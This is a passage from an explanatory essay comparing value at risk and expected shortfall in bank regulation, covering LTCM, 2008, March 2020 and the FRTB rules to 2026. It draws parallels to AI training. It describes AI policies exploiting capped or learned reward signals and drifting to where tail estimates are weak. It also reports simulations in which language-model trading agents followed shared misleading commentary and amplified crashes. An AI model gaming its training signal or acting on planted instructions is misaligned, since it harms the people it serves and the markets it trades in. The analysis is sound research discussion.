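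Crashes widened the errors. In a second market, a crash hit all five assets in about 5% of months. From 50 months of data, the program reported an ES between 2% and 47% when the truth was between 22% and 111%. (An investor who sells borrowed assets can lose more than the original stake.)

Minimizing the variance of returns, which does not target the tail, often worked better than minimizing ES. In the bell-curve market, for example, it gave a true ES between 4.7% and 5.6% with 50 months of data. Variance is easier to estimate because it uses every observation. In a third market with even heavier tails, minimizing ES gave steadier results once there were 200 months of data. That is nearly 17 years, and Lim and colleagues note that risk managers rarely use data older than five years because markets change.

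Real portfolios contain hundreds of assets, and the problem then goes beyond inaccurate estimates. Suppose one share beat another by at least 0.1% in every month of the sample. Buying $1 billion of the first and borrowing and selling $1 billion of the second would have made at least $1 million every month. Because the estimated ES is a gain, the program will keep doubling the position, even though the pattern may have been luck and may fail the next month.

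Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, explains that the chance of such a false pattern is never zero and depends mainly on the ratio of assets to observations. If the program minimizes the single worst loss, the critical ratio for a large portfolio with bell-curve returns is one asset to two observations. With 100 assets and fewer than about 200 observations, some combination of assets will usually appear to make money without risk. Just above 200 observations, a best portfolio usually exists, but the estimation error is still enormous.

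In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) calculated that reducing the error to an acceptable level would take an unrealistically large number of observations for any reasonable number of assets. Using a less extreme tail level, which brings more of the data into the average, did not help much. Fitting a bell curve to the data reduced the error, but not by enough, even though the simulated returns followed one. They expect the problem to be worse for real returns, which have fatter tails.

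None of this makes VaR the better choice. Kondor found the same instability in VaR estimated from a fitted bell curve, and he thought the Basel Committee was right to prefer ES. He recommends regularization, which penalizes large positions so that the program doesn't bet everything on a pattern in a short sample. The penalty introduces some bias, and somebody has to choose its size. But like a cap on face value, it limits the damage without requiring a correct estimate of the risk.

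### From portfolios to trained policies

A trained policy can face the same choice as the bank with its contract, even without a market or a greedy trader. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that saves 1 on each trip but causes damage of 100 with probability 0.8%. Training under a VaR limit at the worst-1% level would permit the shortcut, while training under a suitable ES limit would forbid it, if the developer has enough simulated trips to estimate the probability.

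The results about unlimited size carry over less well. A robot can take the shortcut only once per trip, and accidents on separate trips average out, whereas 10,000 copies of one contract all lose together. Many copies of one AI model resemble the contract only if a single trigger can make them all fail at once. The larger losses that Basak and Shapiro found also depend on having a budget and on protection costing the most in the worst cases. A robot with limited battery power for avoiding different hazards may face a similar trade-off, but many tasks do not involve one.

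AI training can have its own version of limited liability, because the training signal may not reflect harm beyond some point. A simulator that ends the episode when a robot falls records the same cost for a fall onto grass and a fall onto a child. A cost model whose scores stop at 1 gives a bad answer and a catastrophic one the same score if both reach that cap. ES calculated from such scores is capped too, so making a disaster less severe does not improve the objective if its score stays at the cap. Armstrong and Brigo's theorem does not apply directly, because a policy's rewards are usually bounded too. Their remedy of penalizing extreme losses more heavily would still require scores that keep rising with the size of the loss.

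The robustness of ES is harder to transfer to AI training, because Embrechts and colleagues compare a fixed model with a world close to it. During training, the policy changes which situations arise, and it may move towards those where a learned tail estimate had little data. The estimate's error can then grow, even if it was small at the start. Learned reward models are especially prone to this, since people have judged only a small sample of the answers a language model could give.

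Selection error needs the fewest assumptions. It arises whenever a search compares noisy estimates. Training a neural network compares a vast number of possible policies, but their errors are far from independent, so the table of candidates can't be used to estimate the size of the selection error. Unlike banks, developers can often measure the chosen policy again on fresh data without waiting years. For example, they can test an agent trained to hedge options in a simulated market on a million new price paths within hours. Retesting removes the effect of luck in the original sample, provided the developer doesn't keep retraining until the new test looks good as well, but it does not remove errors in the simulator.

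## Forced selling in 1998, 2008 and 2020, and its possible counterpart among AI systems

Retesting a model on fresh data works only if the world stays the same while people act on the model. Markets may change, because a rise in measured risk can make many banks sell at once. This procyclicality, unlike selection error, can arise even when every bank's estimate is accurate.

### A bank that keeps VaR equal to its equity

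Suppose a bank has equity of 10, meaning that its assets are worth 10 more than its debts. It holds as many assets as it can without letting VaR exceed equity. If VaR is 5% of assets, the bank can hold assets of 200, borrowing 190 to fund them. Its leverage, assets divided by equity, is then 20. Under this rule, leverage always equals 1 divided by VaR per unit of assets.

In a calm year measured risk might fall to 4% of assets. The bank can then hold 250, so it borrows another 50 to buy more. If measured risk instead doubles to 10%, the bank can hold only 100 and has to sell half of what it owns.

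Crises usually bring losses as well. If prices fall by 1%, the bank's assets are worth 198 and its equity drops to 8. The amount it must then sell depends on the limit it faces:

| Limit on the bank | Assets allowed | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 0 |
| Leverage of at most 20 | 160 | 38 |
| VaR no higher than equity, measured risk still 5% | 160 | 38 |
| VaR no higher than equity, measured risk now 10% | 80 | 118 |

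A plain cap on leverage also forces sales after a loss, because each unit of equity supported 20 units of assets. Under the VaR rule, the sale is roughly three times as large, because it depends on the higher risk estimate as well as the loss.

One bank could probably find buyers for 118 of assets. But if all the large banks use similar models, the banks that would normally buy are selling too. Prices fall further, which adds new swings to every bank's recent data and raises VaR again.

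### When acting on a forecast changes the risk

Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, call the result endogenous risk, meaning the risk that the financial system's own reactions add to the risk from outside events. Their earlier paper, *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (2009), treats a market's risk as a fixed point, the level at which the risk banks perceive leads them to act in ways that produce exactly that much actual risk.

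A much simpler version than theirs shows the idea:

$$\text{actual risk} = b + k \times \text{perceived risk}$$

Here *b* is the risk from outside events and *k* is the strength of the banks' reaction. The fixed point is *b*/(1 − *k*), which is 5% when *b* is 2.5% and *k* is 0.5. If *b* rises to 3.5%, banks that still perceive a risk of 5% face an actual risk of 6%. When they notice and sell, the actual risk rises to 6.5%, then 6.75%, and eventually settles at 7%. The increase of one percentage point in *b* has then raised the actual risk by two points. With *k* at 0.8 it would raise it by five, and with *k* at 1 or more the risk would never settle.

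At the original fixed point, the banks both perceive and face a risk of 5%, so their models pass every backtest. But half of that risk comes from the banks' own reactions.

The traders in the published models are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. Daníelsson and colleagues chose this assumption so that any retreat from risk must come from the system rather than the traders' own caution. The market still behaves as if traders' appetite for risk rose and fell. Prices of unrelated assets also start to move together, which weakens diversification.

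Results from other theoretical work are more mixed. In Adrian and Boyarchenko's model (*Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability*, 2014), risk-based limits bring faster growth and calmer normal times than constant leverage would, but also occasional systemic crises. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* describes a model in which a VaR rule amplifies shocks to the economy but can sometimes dampen the effect of loan defaults on banks. None of these models can establish how large *k* is in a real market.

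### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund that bet, broadly, that markets would return to calm and the extra yield on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. The fund earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion, or 36% of its capital, to its investors, apparently without reducing its positions. That alone raised its leverage by more than half, according to figures in the US government's report, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999).

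On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying part of its debt. Investors rushed into the safest assets, and the gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August. It ended the month with $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, which was 54 times its remaining capital and about 26 times the capital it had held in January.

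LTCM now needed to shrink but couldn't. Some of its futures positions made up well over 10% of all open contracts in their markets, so selling them quickly would have moved prices against the fund. Its lenders asked for more collateral, and many wanted to value its positions at the low prices that a forced sale would bring. On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted.

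LTCM's risk models relied on data from calmer years and left out the effect of the fund's own positions on prices. Before the crisis, the fund had maintained that its risk was similar to that of holding American shares without borrowing.

No VaR rule forced LTCM to sell in 1998, because hedge funds had no risk-based capital requirement. Its losses and its lenders put it under pressure. The case for blaming VaR rests on other institutions. The Bank for International Settlements, in *Turmoil in asset markets* (1999), argued that risk-management systems may have added to the strain because they implied institutions "liquidating their positions in a declining market". It also described how investors who faced demands for cash sold whatever they still could, which spread the trouble to government bonds. Assets with no connection to Russia fell because the same investors owned them, much as in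 the models of endogenous risk.

Critics pointed out that the evidence for this feedback was thin. In *Bank Trading Revenues, VaR, and Market Risk*, O'Brien and Berkowitz (2004) noted that the arguments were mainly theoretical, with some support from particular crises. Studies of American banks also found little sign of the similar positions that the feedback requires. Jorion's *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* found low correlations between banks' trading revenues, as Jorion's 2002 reply to critics had. In *Estimating Bank Trading Risk*, O'Brien and Berkowitz found that large dealers had different exposures to most markets, except interest rates.

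Low correlations in ordinary quarters are only mildly reassuring, because positions that look unrelated in calm markets can fall together once their owners need cash. Later research also provides evidence against low correlations. Using weekly data, Falato, Iercosan and Zikes (2021) estimate in *Banks as Regulated Traders* that American banks' trading profits depended heavily on the stock market until the Volcker Rule, which restricted banks' trading for their own profit.

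### Leverage in 2008

The best evidence that banks behave like the one with equity of 10 comes from Adrian and Shin's *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014). They studied the five largest American investment banks and the three commercial banks with the largest trading businesses. As the crisis developed, the banks' VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five times its pre-crisis standard deviation. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, their leverage fell by more than five standard deviations. VaR divided by equity hardly changed, as expected if the banks were following the rule.

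The banks mostly adjusted by changing how much they borrowed. When American securities dealers' assets grew or shrank in a quarter between 1990 and 2012, their debt changed by nearly the same amount, while their equity barely moved.

Individual banks fit the rule less closely. If an investment bank followed it exactly, its leverage would halve when its VaR per dollar of assets doubled, but Adrian and Shin's estimates imply a fall of only 23% to 28%. For the eight banks as a group, though, leverage and measured risk moved almost one for one during the crisis.

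The pattern can also arise without a VaR rule, because assets are the numerator of leverage and the denominator of VaR per unit of assets. Suppose lenders refuse to renew a bank's loans, and it halves its assets from 200 to 100 by getting rid of its safest holdings. Its VaR stays at 10. Leverage falls from 20 to 10 and VaR per unit of assets rises from 5% to 10%, just as they would if the bank had followed a VaR rule.

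Lenders' doubts probably mattered. Changes in leverage were more strongly correlated with changes in the cost of insuring against the banks' default (−0.52) than with VaR per dollar of assets (−0.33). VaR also peaked late, in June 2009, six months after the volatility implied by option prices and well after the steepest fall in leverage.

Adrian and Shin show that a VaR rule could arise without a regulator. In their theoretical model, a lender limits how much a bank can borrow because it worries that the bank will gamble with the money. Under fairly general conditions, the best limit keeps the bank's probability of failure constant. This is a VaR rule, and it forces the bank to shrink whenever risk rises.

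So banks would have sold in 2008 even without VaR-based regulation, but risk-based limits in general can still make forced sales larger. In the example, a 1% loss forces a sale of 38 under a fixed leverage cap and 118 when the limit also tightens as measured risk rises. The effect on the price is the same whether a regulator, a lender or the bank's own risk manager set the limit.

### March 2020

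When the COVID-19 pandemic reached Europe and America, the S&P 500 fell by 12% in a single day. It had fallen by more than half that much on only 1% of days in 2007–2009. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the largest American banks had 57 VaR exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. A correct model would have produced about 0.6 per bank.

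Under the 1996 penalty scale, six exceptions raise a bank's multiplier from 3 to 3.5, which increases the charge by a sixth. American regulators first froze the multipliers at their end-2019 values, then disregarded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March 2020. The freeze spared banks about $3.3 billion of capital, 9% of what the rule would otherwise have required for market risk. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, reported at the time that regulators in Canada, Switzerland and the UK had also softened the effect.

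The regulators reasoned that the market had changed and the models were no worse than before. To check this, Abboud and colleagues applied several standard VaR models to a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model, which reacted to new volatility every day, still had six exceptions, and a historical simulation model had nine. The banks' 6.3 exceptions were respectable by comparison, although their habit of setting VaR too high in calm times may have helped.

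Suspending the penalty was sensible in March 2020. But if regulators forgive exceptions whenever many banks have them at once, each bank has less reason to prepare its model for days when they all lose money together.

It is hard to tell whether the suspension prevented forced selling. The largest banks lost money on positions they already held but made more than that on new trades, and trading volumes rose, whereas in 2008 they had dried up. This does not look like a selling spiral, but central banks were lending and buying assets at the same time, so nobody can observe what the banks would have done without that help. The capital rule in force in 2020 was also less sensitive to new volatility than the 1996 rule, because part of it used stressed VaR, which is calculated using data from a past crisis.

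A liquidity rule had a similar fault. It required banks to hold cash-like assets against collateral calls, based on the largest calls they had faced in the recent past. The Basel Committee found in *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* that this requirement rose by about 43% on average between December 2019 and June 2020, after the shock had happened. It also found that banks' efforts to protect their liquidity had not added much to the turmoil. Limits based on recent data clearly tightened at the wrong moment in 2020, but the evidence that this made the crisis worse is weak.

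### What the feedback needs

The spiral continues only if three conditions hold: estimates rely on recent data, many actors have similar estimates, and their actions change what they are estimating. A bank that always assumed a VaR of 10% of assets would not have to sell when volatility doubled. Banks with different estimates could buy from one another, and a small investor can sell everything without moving the price. UBS's mortgage tranches, by contrast, would have lost heavily from defaults even if nobody had been forced to sell.

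One very large actor can also count as "many actors," as LTCM did in some futures markets. A thousand copies of one AI model may likewise behave like a single large trader.

In 2020, the machine-learning researchers Perdomo and co-authors gave the name performative prediction to forecasts that alter what they forecast. They considered a developer who repeatedly releases a model, collects new data that the model has influenced, and retrains on those data. They proved that this process settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the training problem is mathematically well behaved, which for neural networks it usually isn't. The limit on how strongly the data respond plays the same role as keeping *k* below 1. The resulting model is the best one for the data it helps to create, but a different model might have led to a better outcome, just as the banks' 5% forecast was accurate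 but came with twice the necessary risk.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

If different AI models made unrelated errors, a crowd of them would be safer than any one. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this by asking seven language models to trade in 64 made-up scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between the price and the share's stated fair value. They then compared what was left across models. With *s*² for the variance of one model's leftover trading, *r* for the average correlation between models and *N* for their number, the variance of the average is:

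$$\frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{N} + r\,s^2$$

The first term shrinks as more models join, but the second does not. In the experiment, *s*² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5. Adding more such models therefore cannot reduce the variance of their combined leftover trading below about half that of a single model.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. If that holds up, buying models from several companies offers less protection than one might expect. But seven models yield only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would give. Some of the leftover trading may also have been sensible.

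Other experiments have had similar results. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a study of a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If all pairs were equally correlated, the correlation would be nearly 0.7.

### Trading agents

AI trading agents are the AI systems most likely to combine all three ingredients. They react to current prices and news, many of them use the same few models, and their orders move prices if they trade enough. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, an American broker, had more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026, and that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. The agents' effect on prices depends on how much money they control, which can't be inferred from the number of accounts.

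The evidence on their combined effect comes from simulations. Ross and colleagues built a market for one share, in which copies of one language model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, replacing more of the random traders with them kept the price closer to the share's true value, because the models agreed on the right answer.

The researchers then showed every agent the same commentary, which claimed that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. With no random traders left, the average pricing error grew to between five and seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. The commentary told the agents to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. No agent had to sell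 because of a risk limit. The experiment shows that a shared error can move a price, which is one step of the spiral.

Wang and Saxena studied something closer to forced selling. They simulated a crash the size of the American "flash crash" of 2010, in which share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The simulated price fell by 9.2%, but by 17.3% with 400 agents whose language model sold as prices dropped. Automatic trading halts and hard loss limits outside the language model removed the extra fall. How far a real market would drop depends on the agents' share of trading, which nobody knows.

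Some experiments suggest that AI agents could be steadier than people. Herding usually means copying others instead of using one's own information. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers found less of it among language-model agents than among human subjects. In a different experiment, models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings appeared in their instructions. The Federal Reserve result is less reassuring about crashes than about imitation, because agents that ignore one another can still sell together if they read the same news and reason in the same way.

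Nobody has measured any of this in live trading. The survey found no study that tracks coordination between different firms' agents in a real market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another review, calls simultaneous selling by similar agents plausible but notes the lack of research on their effect at scale. The simulations give good reason to use halts and position limits, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a crash is.

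### Outside markets

The same feedback could arise wherever many AI systems share a resource that they can crowd or deplete. Suppose thousands of delivery robots choose routes using the same learned estimate of accident risk, updated every day. After an accident on one street, they all switch to another, which becomes crowded and dangerous, so the next update sends them somewhere else. A tail-risk objective would make these swings larger if the estimate depended mostly on a few recent accidents. Robots that updated slowly, or at different times, would spread out.

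A single developer can create a milder version. Suppose a company loosens a chatbot's safety filter whenever recent conversations contain little harm. If the filter was keeping harm low, harm returns, the company tightens the filter, and the cycle starts again. Like the bank that bought another 50 of assets in a calm year, the company has mistaken the effect of its caution for safer conditions. Harm rises and falls repeatedly but doesn't spiral, because other companies' chatbots don't have to react.

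Neither problem should affect a single system in a world it barely changes. When a warehouse robot raises its estimate of the chance that a shelf will fall, it slows down, and the danger stays the same or shrinks, so its caution does not create a need for more caution. The estimate may still be wrong, and training may still lead the robot towards places where the estimate is too low. Most experiments with tail-risk objectives likewise test one policy in a simulator with fixed rules. They can reveal model risk and gaming, but not procyclicality, even if thousands of copies of the same policy would later produce it.

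## How expected shortfall came to replace value at risk, 2009–2026

The Basel Committee began to repair its 1996 rule in July 2009 but kept VaR. It proposed replacing VaR with ES in 2012 and finished the new rules in 2019. As of December 2026, those rules still do not set banks' capital requirements in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. Where they do apply, few banks use their own models to calculate ES.

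### The 2009 additions

In its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009), the Basel Committee accepted that the 1996 rule had missed some key risks in banks' trading portfolios. Its main addition was stressed VaR. A bank puts its current positions through its usual model, but uses price changes from a year of significant losses, such as 2008, instead of the most recent year. The capital charge is then the sum of two parts, each based on a 60-day average:

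$$\text{Charge} = 3 \times \mathrm{VaR} + 3 \times \text{stressed VaR}$$

Suppose a bank has a ten-day VaR of $30 million and a stressed VaR of $60 million. Its charge rises from $90 million under the old rule to $270 million under the new one. If markets become turbulent and ordinary VaR doubles, the new charge rises by a third, to $360 million, whereas the old charge would have doubled. The Basel Committee expected stressed VaR to make the requirement less cyclical in this way. But under either rule, the bank has to find another $90 million while prices are falling.

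A second addition covered defaults and credit downgrades over a year, which a ten-day VaR largely leaves out. The Committee also stopped banks from using their own models for most securitized products and set fixed charges instead. For a AAA-rated CDO made of other mortgage-backed securities, the charge was 3.2% of the position's value. On UBS's $50 billion of super senior tranches, this would have been $1.6 billion, far less than the $21.7 billion the bank lost on them. But if the tranches earned $50 million a year, as in the earlier example, the return on that capital would have been about 3%, and UBS would have had little reason to buy so many.

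As an exception, the Committee still let banks model portfolios of credit derivatives like JPMorgan's. This exception led to the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which produced the 2012 warning of a $6.3 billion loss. According to DerivSource, the Committee's impact study found that, excluding those portfolios, the 2009 changes would increase average trading-book capital requirements by two to three times.

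### The trading-book review

The 2009 package largely built on the old framework, so the Basel Committee started a more fundamental review alongside it (Basel Committee, 2012). According to its second consultation paper, the Committee began by assessing "what went wrong". It also drew on its own investigations into how much risk-weighted assets varied between banks.

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book*, published on 3 May 2012, a week before JPMorgan disclosed its loss, proposed replacing VaR with ES. Orrick's *Basel Consultative Document on Trading Book Capital Requirements* lists the other main proposals, including a firmer boundary between the trading book and the banking book, where banks keep most of their loans. Banks had been able to lower their capital requirements by moving positions across that boundary. Under the final rules, a bank that lowers its requirement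 this way has to hold the difference as extra capital.

The Committee adopted the rules in January 2016 and published a revised version in January 2019. Bankers call them FRTB, after the review.

### A more cautious estimate

The Committee chose ES at the worst-2.5% level because it nearly equals VaR at the worst-1% level when losses follow a bell curve (2.34 standard deviations compared with 2.33). Under the fat-tailed Student's *t* distribution used earlier, ES is only about 7% higher than VaR. The change matters much more for rare, large losses. The earlier contract with a rare loss, whose VaR was a gain of 1, has an ES equal to a loss of 31.

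The separate charge for defaults still uses VaR, at the worst-0.1% level over one year. This is an odd choice, since defaults produce the sort of losses that VaR handled badly in the two-loan example.

To prevent a few calm years from making a portfolio look safe, the rules calibrate ES to a stress period. The bank looks back at least to 2007 for the twelve months that would have hurt its current portfolio most. Many of the prices it needs did not exist then, so it uses a reduced set of risk factors (the prices and rates that determine a portfolio's value) with a long enough history, and scales up the result:

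$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, stress}} \times \frac{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{full, today}}}{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{reduced, today}}}$$

The ratio of the full set's current ES to the reduced set's may not be less than 1. If the reduced set gives 100 in the stress period and 40 today, while the full set gives 50 today, the bank's ES is 100 × 50/40 = 125. If current volatility doubles, both of today's figures double and ES stays at 125. This method deals with procyclicality much better than adding stressed VaR to ordinary VaR, but it still assumes that the next crisis will resemble an earlier one.

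UBS had badly overestimated how quickly it could sell its tranches. The new rules assign each type of risk factor a liquidity horizon, the time a bank might need to sell or hedge the position in a stressed market:

| Risk factor | Horizon in trading days | A ten-day ES of 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Share price, large company | 10 | 10.0 |
| Share price, small company | 20 | 14.1 |
| Credit spread, investment-grade company | 40 | 20.0 |
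| Credit spread, high-yield company | 60 | 24.5 |
| Other credit spreads | 120 | 34.6 |

The longest horizon is about six months, the low end of the range UBS's risk managers estimated in 2002. The scaling uses the square root of time, a shortcut that can be badly wrong when volatility persists. The horizons also don't depend on the size of the position, although size was the main reason JPMorgan could not get out of its trades in 2012.

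The new rules also include a safeguard for risk factors with too few prices to support a model. A bank may include a risk factor in its ES only if it can show enough real prices, such as 24 in the past year with no long gaps. For other factors, it must estimate the loss in a stress scenario and hold capital for that amount separately, with limited allowance for diversification. If ten such factors each have a stress loss of 10, the usual formula gives a charge of 65, about twice what it would be if the factors were independent. A lack of data like UBS's therefore raises the capital required for a position instead of making the position look safe.

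### Checks on the bank

Under the 1996 rule, a supervisor judged a bank's model mainly by its results for the whole bank, so a bad model on one desk could go unnoticed if the models on other desks were good. Under FRTB, supervisors approve models desk by desk. A desk loses its approval if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the worst-1% level, or more than 30 at the worst-2.5% level. These limits are generous. A model that produces exceptions four times as often as it should would stay within the 12-exception limit in about 80% of years.

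Each desk must also pass the profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks whether the risk model describes the positions the desk holds. Every day the bank calculates the profit or loss on the same positions twice, once with the full pricing models behind its accounts and once with the simplified version inside the risk model. Over 250 days, the two series must rise and fall together (a rank correlation above 0.80 is a clear pass, below 0.70 a failure). They must also have similar distributions. To check this, the bank takes each possible profit or loss and compares the share of days below it in the two series. If the largest difference is below 0.09, the desk clearly passes this part of the test, and if it is above 0.12, the desk fails.

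JPMorgan's spreadsheet error shows why the test has two parts. Suppose a risk model halves every daily result. The rank correlation is perfect, because the best and worst days stay in the same order. But if results follow a bell curve, the largest difference between the cumulative distributions is about 0.16, so the desk fails. A desk that left positions out of its model, as UBS did with its hedged tranches, would also show a mismatch once their prices began to move.

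The test is hardest to pass for desks that hedge well. Suppose a desk's positions swing by 100 a day and hedges reduce the swing to 1. If the risk model makes independent errors of about 1 a day, the rank correlation is roughly 0.69 and the desk fails. An unhedged desk with the same errors would have a correlation of nearly 1. The model is equally accurate for both desks, but its errors are about as large as the hedged desk's remaining profit or loss.

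The last safeguard is a floor, which requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what standard formulas would give. If a bank's only business is trading, and its model gives 40 when the formula gives 100, the requirement is still 72.5, and lowering the model's estimate further would not reduce the requirement. The floor limits the damage from both errors and gaming without anyone needing to tell them apart, but it also removes the reward for an accurate model of a portfolio that is much safer than the formula implies.

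### Whether anyone can test an ES forecast

While the Committee was working on the review, some critics argued that nobody could properly backtest ES, citing a 2011 paper by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting about how to score forecasts. A sound scoring rule gives the lowest average score to a forecaster who reports the true value. Squared error does this for forecasts of an average. A VaR forecast *x* can be scored with *ax* + max(*L* − *x*, 0), where *L* is the loss and *a* is the probability of a loss beyond the true VaR. Raising the forecast adds a little to the score every day, but a forecast that is too low adds a lot on days with large losses. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if such a rule exists, and Gneiting showed that none exists for ES on its own.

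A small example shows why. On quiet days a portfolio always loses 40, so its ES, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, is 40. On wild days it loses 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so its ES is also 40. Suppose a scoring rule gave its best average score to a forecast of 40 on each kind of day. Then 40 would also get the best average score if quiet and wild days were equally likely and the forecaster could not tell which was coming. But 40 would be the wrong forecast, because the worst 2.5% of that mixture consists of a 0.5% chance of losing 100 and a 2% chance of losing 40, which gives an ES of 52.

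Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that elicitability matters for ranking competing models, and a supervisor usually wants to know whether one model is acceptable. Counting VaR exceptions does not depend on a scoring rule either. They proposed several direct tests of ES. In one, the bank takes each day when the loss exceeded VaR, divides the loss by that day's ES forecast, and adds up the results. At the worst-2.5% level, a year of 250 days should produce a total of 6.25, so the test statistic is

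$$Z = \frac{1}{6.25}\sum_{\text{exceptions}} \frac{L_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t} - 1$$

A simple count of six exceptions is the same whatever their size, but *Z* rises with their size. If the six are on average as large as the forecast ES, *Z* is −0.04. If they are on average three times as large as the forecast ES, *Z* is 1.88, well above the value of about 0.7 that a correct model would exceed in only one year in twenty.

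In 2016, Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed that scoring also becomes possible if the forecaster reports VaR and ES together. With *v* for the VaR forecast and *e* for the ES forecast, which must be positive, one suitable score is

$$S = \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{\max(L-v,\,0)}{a}\right) + \ln e$$

The part in brackets is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so its average is lowest when *v* is the true VaR, and that lowest average is the true ES. This leaves the true ES divided by *e*, plus the logarithm of *e*, and this sum is lowest when *e* is the true ES.

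These replies answer the objection in principle, though any test of ES depends on a few extreme days and so needs a lot of data. The Committee nevertheless kept VaR for its backtests. A bank calculates its capital with ES, while its supervisor counts losses beyond VaR. That count still doesn't reflect the size of those losses, even though the Committee adopted ES to take their size into account.

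### The rules in December 2026

The Committee's members agreed to apply the rules from January 2022, then postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan have adopted them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (4 June 2026) describes two further delays, which moved the EU start date to 1 January 2027. The Commission had no power to delay again, so it softened the rules until the end of 2029.

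During those three years, the attribution test will be a monitoring tool with no direct effect on capital. Banks will need fewer observed prices before they can model a risk factor, and they may run their models weekly instead of daily. The default charge in internal models will treat governments as if they could not default. A bank whose requirement would rise under the new rules may also apply a multiplier that keeps the requirement near its level under the older rules.

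The European Commission's reasons are partly technical, because desks have failed the attribution test even where their models may not have been at fault, and partly competitive, because EU banks could lose business to banks in countries with easier or later rules. The UK plans to apply the standard formula from 2027 and internal models only from 2028. In April, its regulators were still studying the American and European proposals before settling their own rules for models, according to *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026).

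American banks still calculate VaR and stressed VaR under the 2009 approach. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting on March 19, 2026* (2026) lists new proposals for the largest banks and for other banks with significant trading. These proposals replaced a 2023 plan that would have raised large banks' requirements considerably. They would apply market-risk requirements only to banks with at least $5 billion of trading assets and liabilities, up from $1 billion. The Federal Reserve Board will vote on the final rules on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article that cites the Board's meeting notice. Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

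Market-risk experts cited in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) say that several small differences in the American rules would together give banks more reason to use models. The EU is already planning permanent changes to keep up. These would probably leave out a temporary discount on the standard formula, Wilkes (2026) reported on 3 December in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

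### Why banks gave up their models

UBS and the Bank of Montreal (BMO), which already operate under FRTB, both chose the standard formula over their own models, as Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. The European Commission describes the adoption of internal models worldwide as "very limited" and identifies the treatment of risk factors with too few prices as a key obstacle.

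A bank may have little incentive to use its own model. Suppose the standard formula requires capital of 100. The bank's ES might produce a charge of 60, and the risk factors it cannot model might add 20, so the model would save 20. A better model could save a trading-only bank at most 27.5, because of the floor. To use a model, the bank has to collect price data, maintain two sets of daily results for every desk, and accept that a desk may fail a test and have to return to the formula at short notice. It must also still calculate the standard formula, because the floor depends on it.

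The retreat from models also reinforces itself. Outside data firms could supply many of the missing prices, but the Commission notes that they have developed few such services, partly because so few banks use models. With less data, banks have more risk factors they cannot model, so the banks that try to use models face higher capital charges.

Looser rules may not reverse this. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's temporary relief had done little by October to encourage banks to use the internal models approach (IMA). Risk managers expected the American-inspired reforms to increase its use only slightly, and only on certain desks, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026).

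### The price of a number that is hard to game

Each safeguard responds to a real failure, and most of them would probably have helped at UBS or JPMorgan. Together they made using a model honestly so expensive that many banks prefer a formula that uses much less information about their positions. Some of that cost was unnecessary, because an attribution test that fails a well-hedged desk for small errors does little to stop gaming. But the cost of requiring real prices is justified, because a bank without them has no sound basis for its estimate.

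A standard formula is harder for a bank to manipulate than an internal model, because the bank does not choose the formula's data or assumptions. But the bank still chooses its positions, and it can look for assets whose fixed charge is too low for their risk. Because every bank faces the same charges, many may find the same assets. This was the argument for internal models in 1996, and it still applies.

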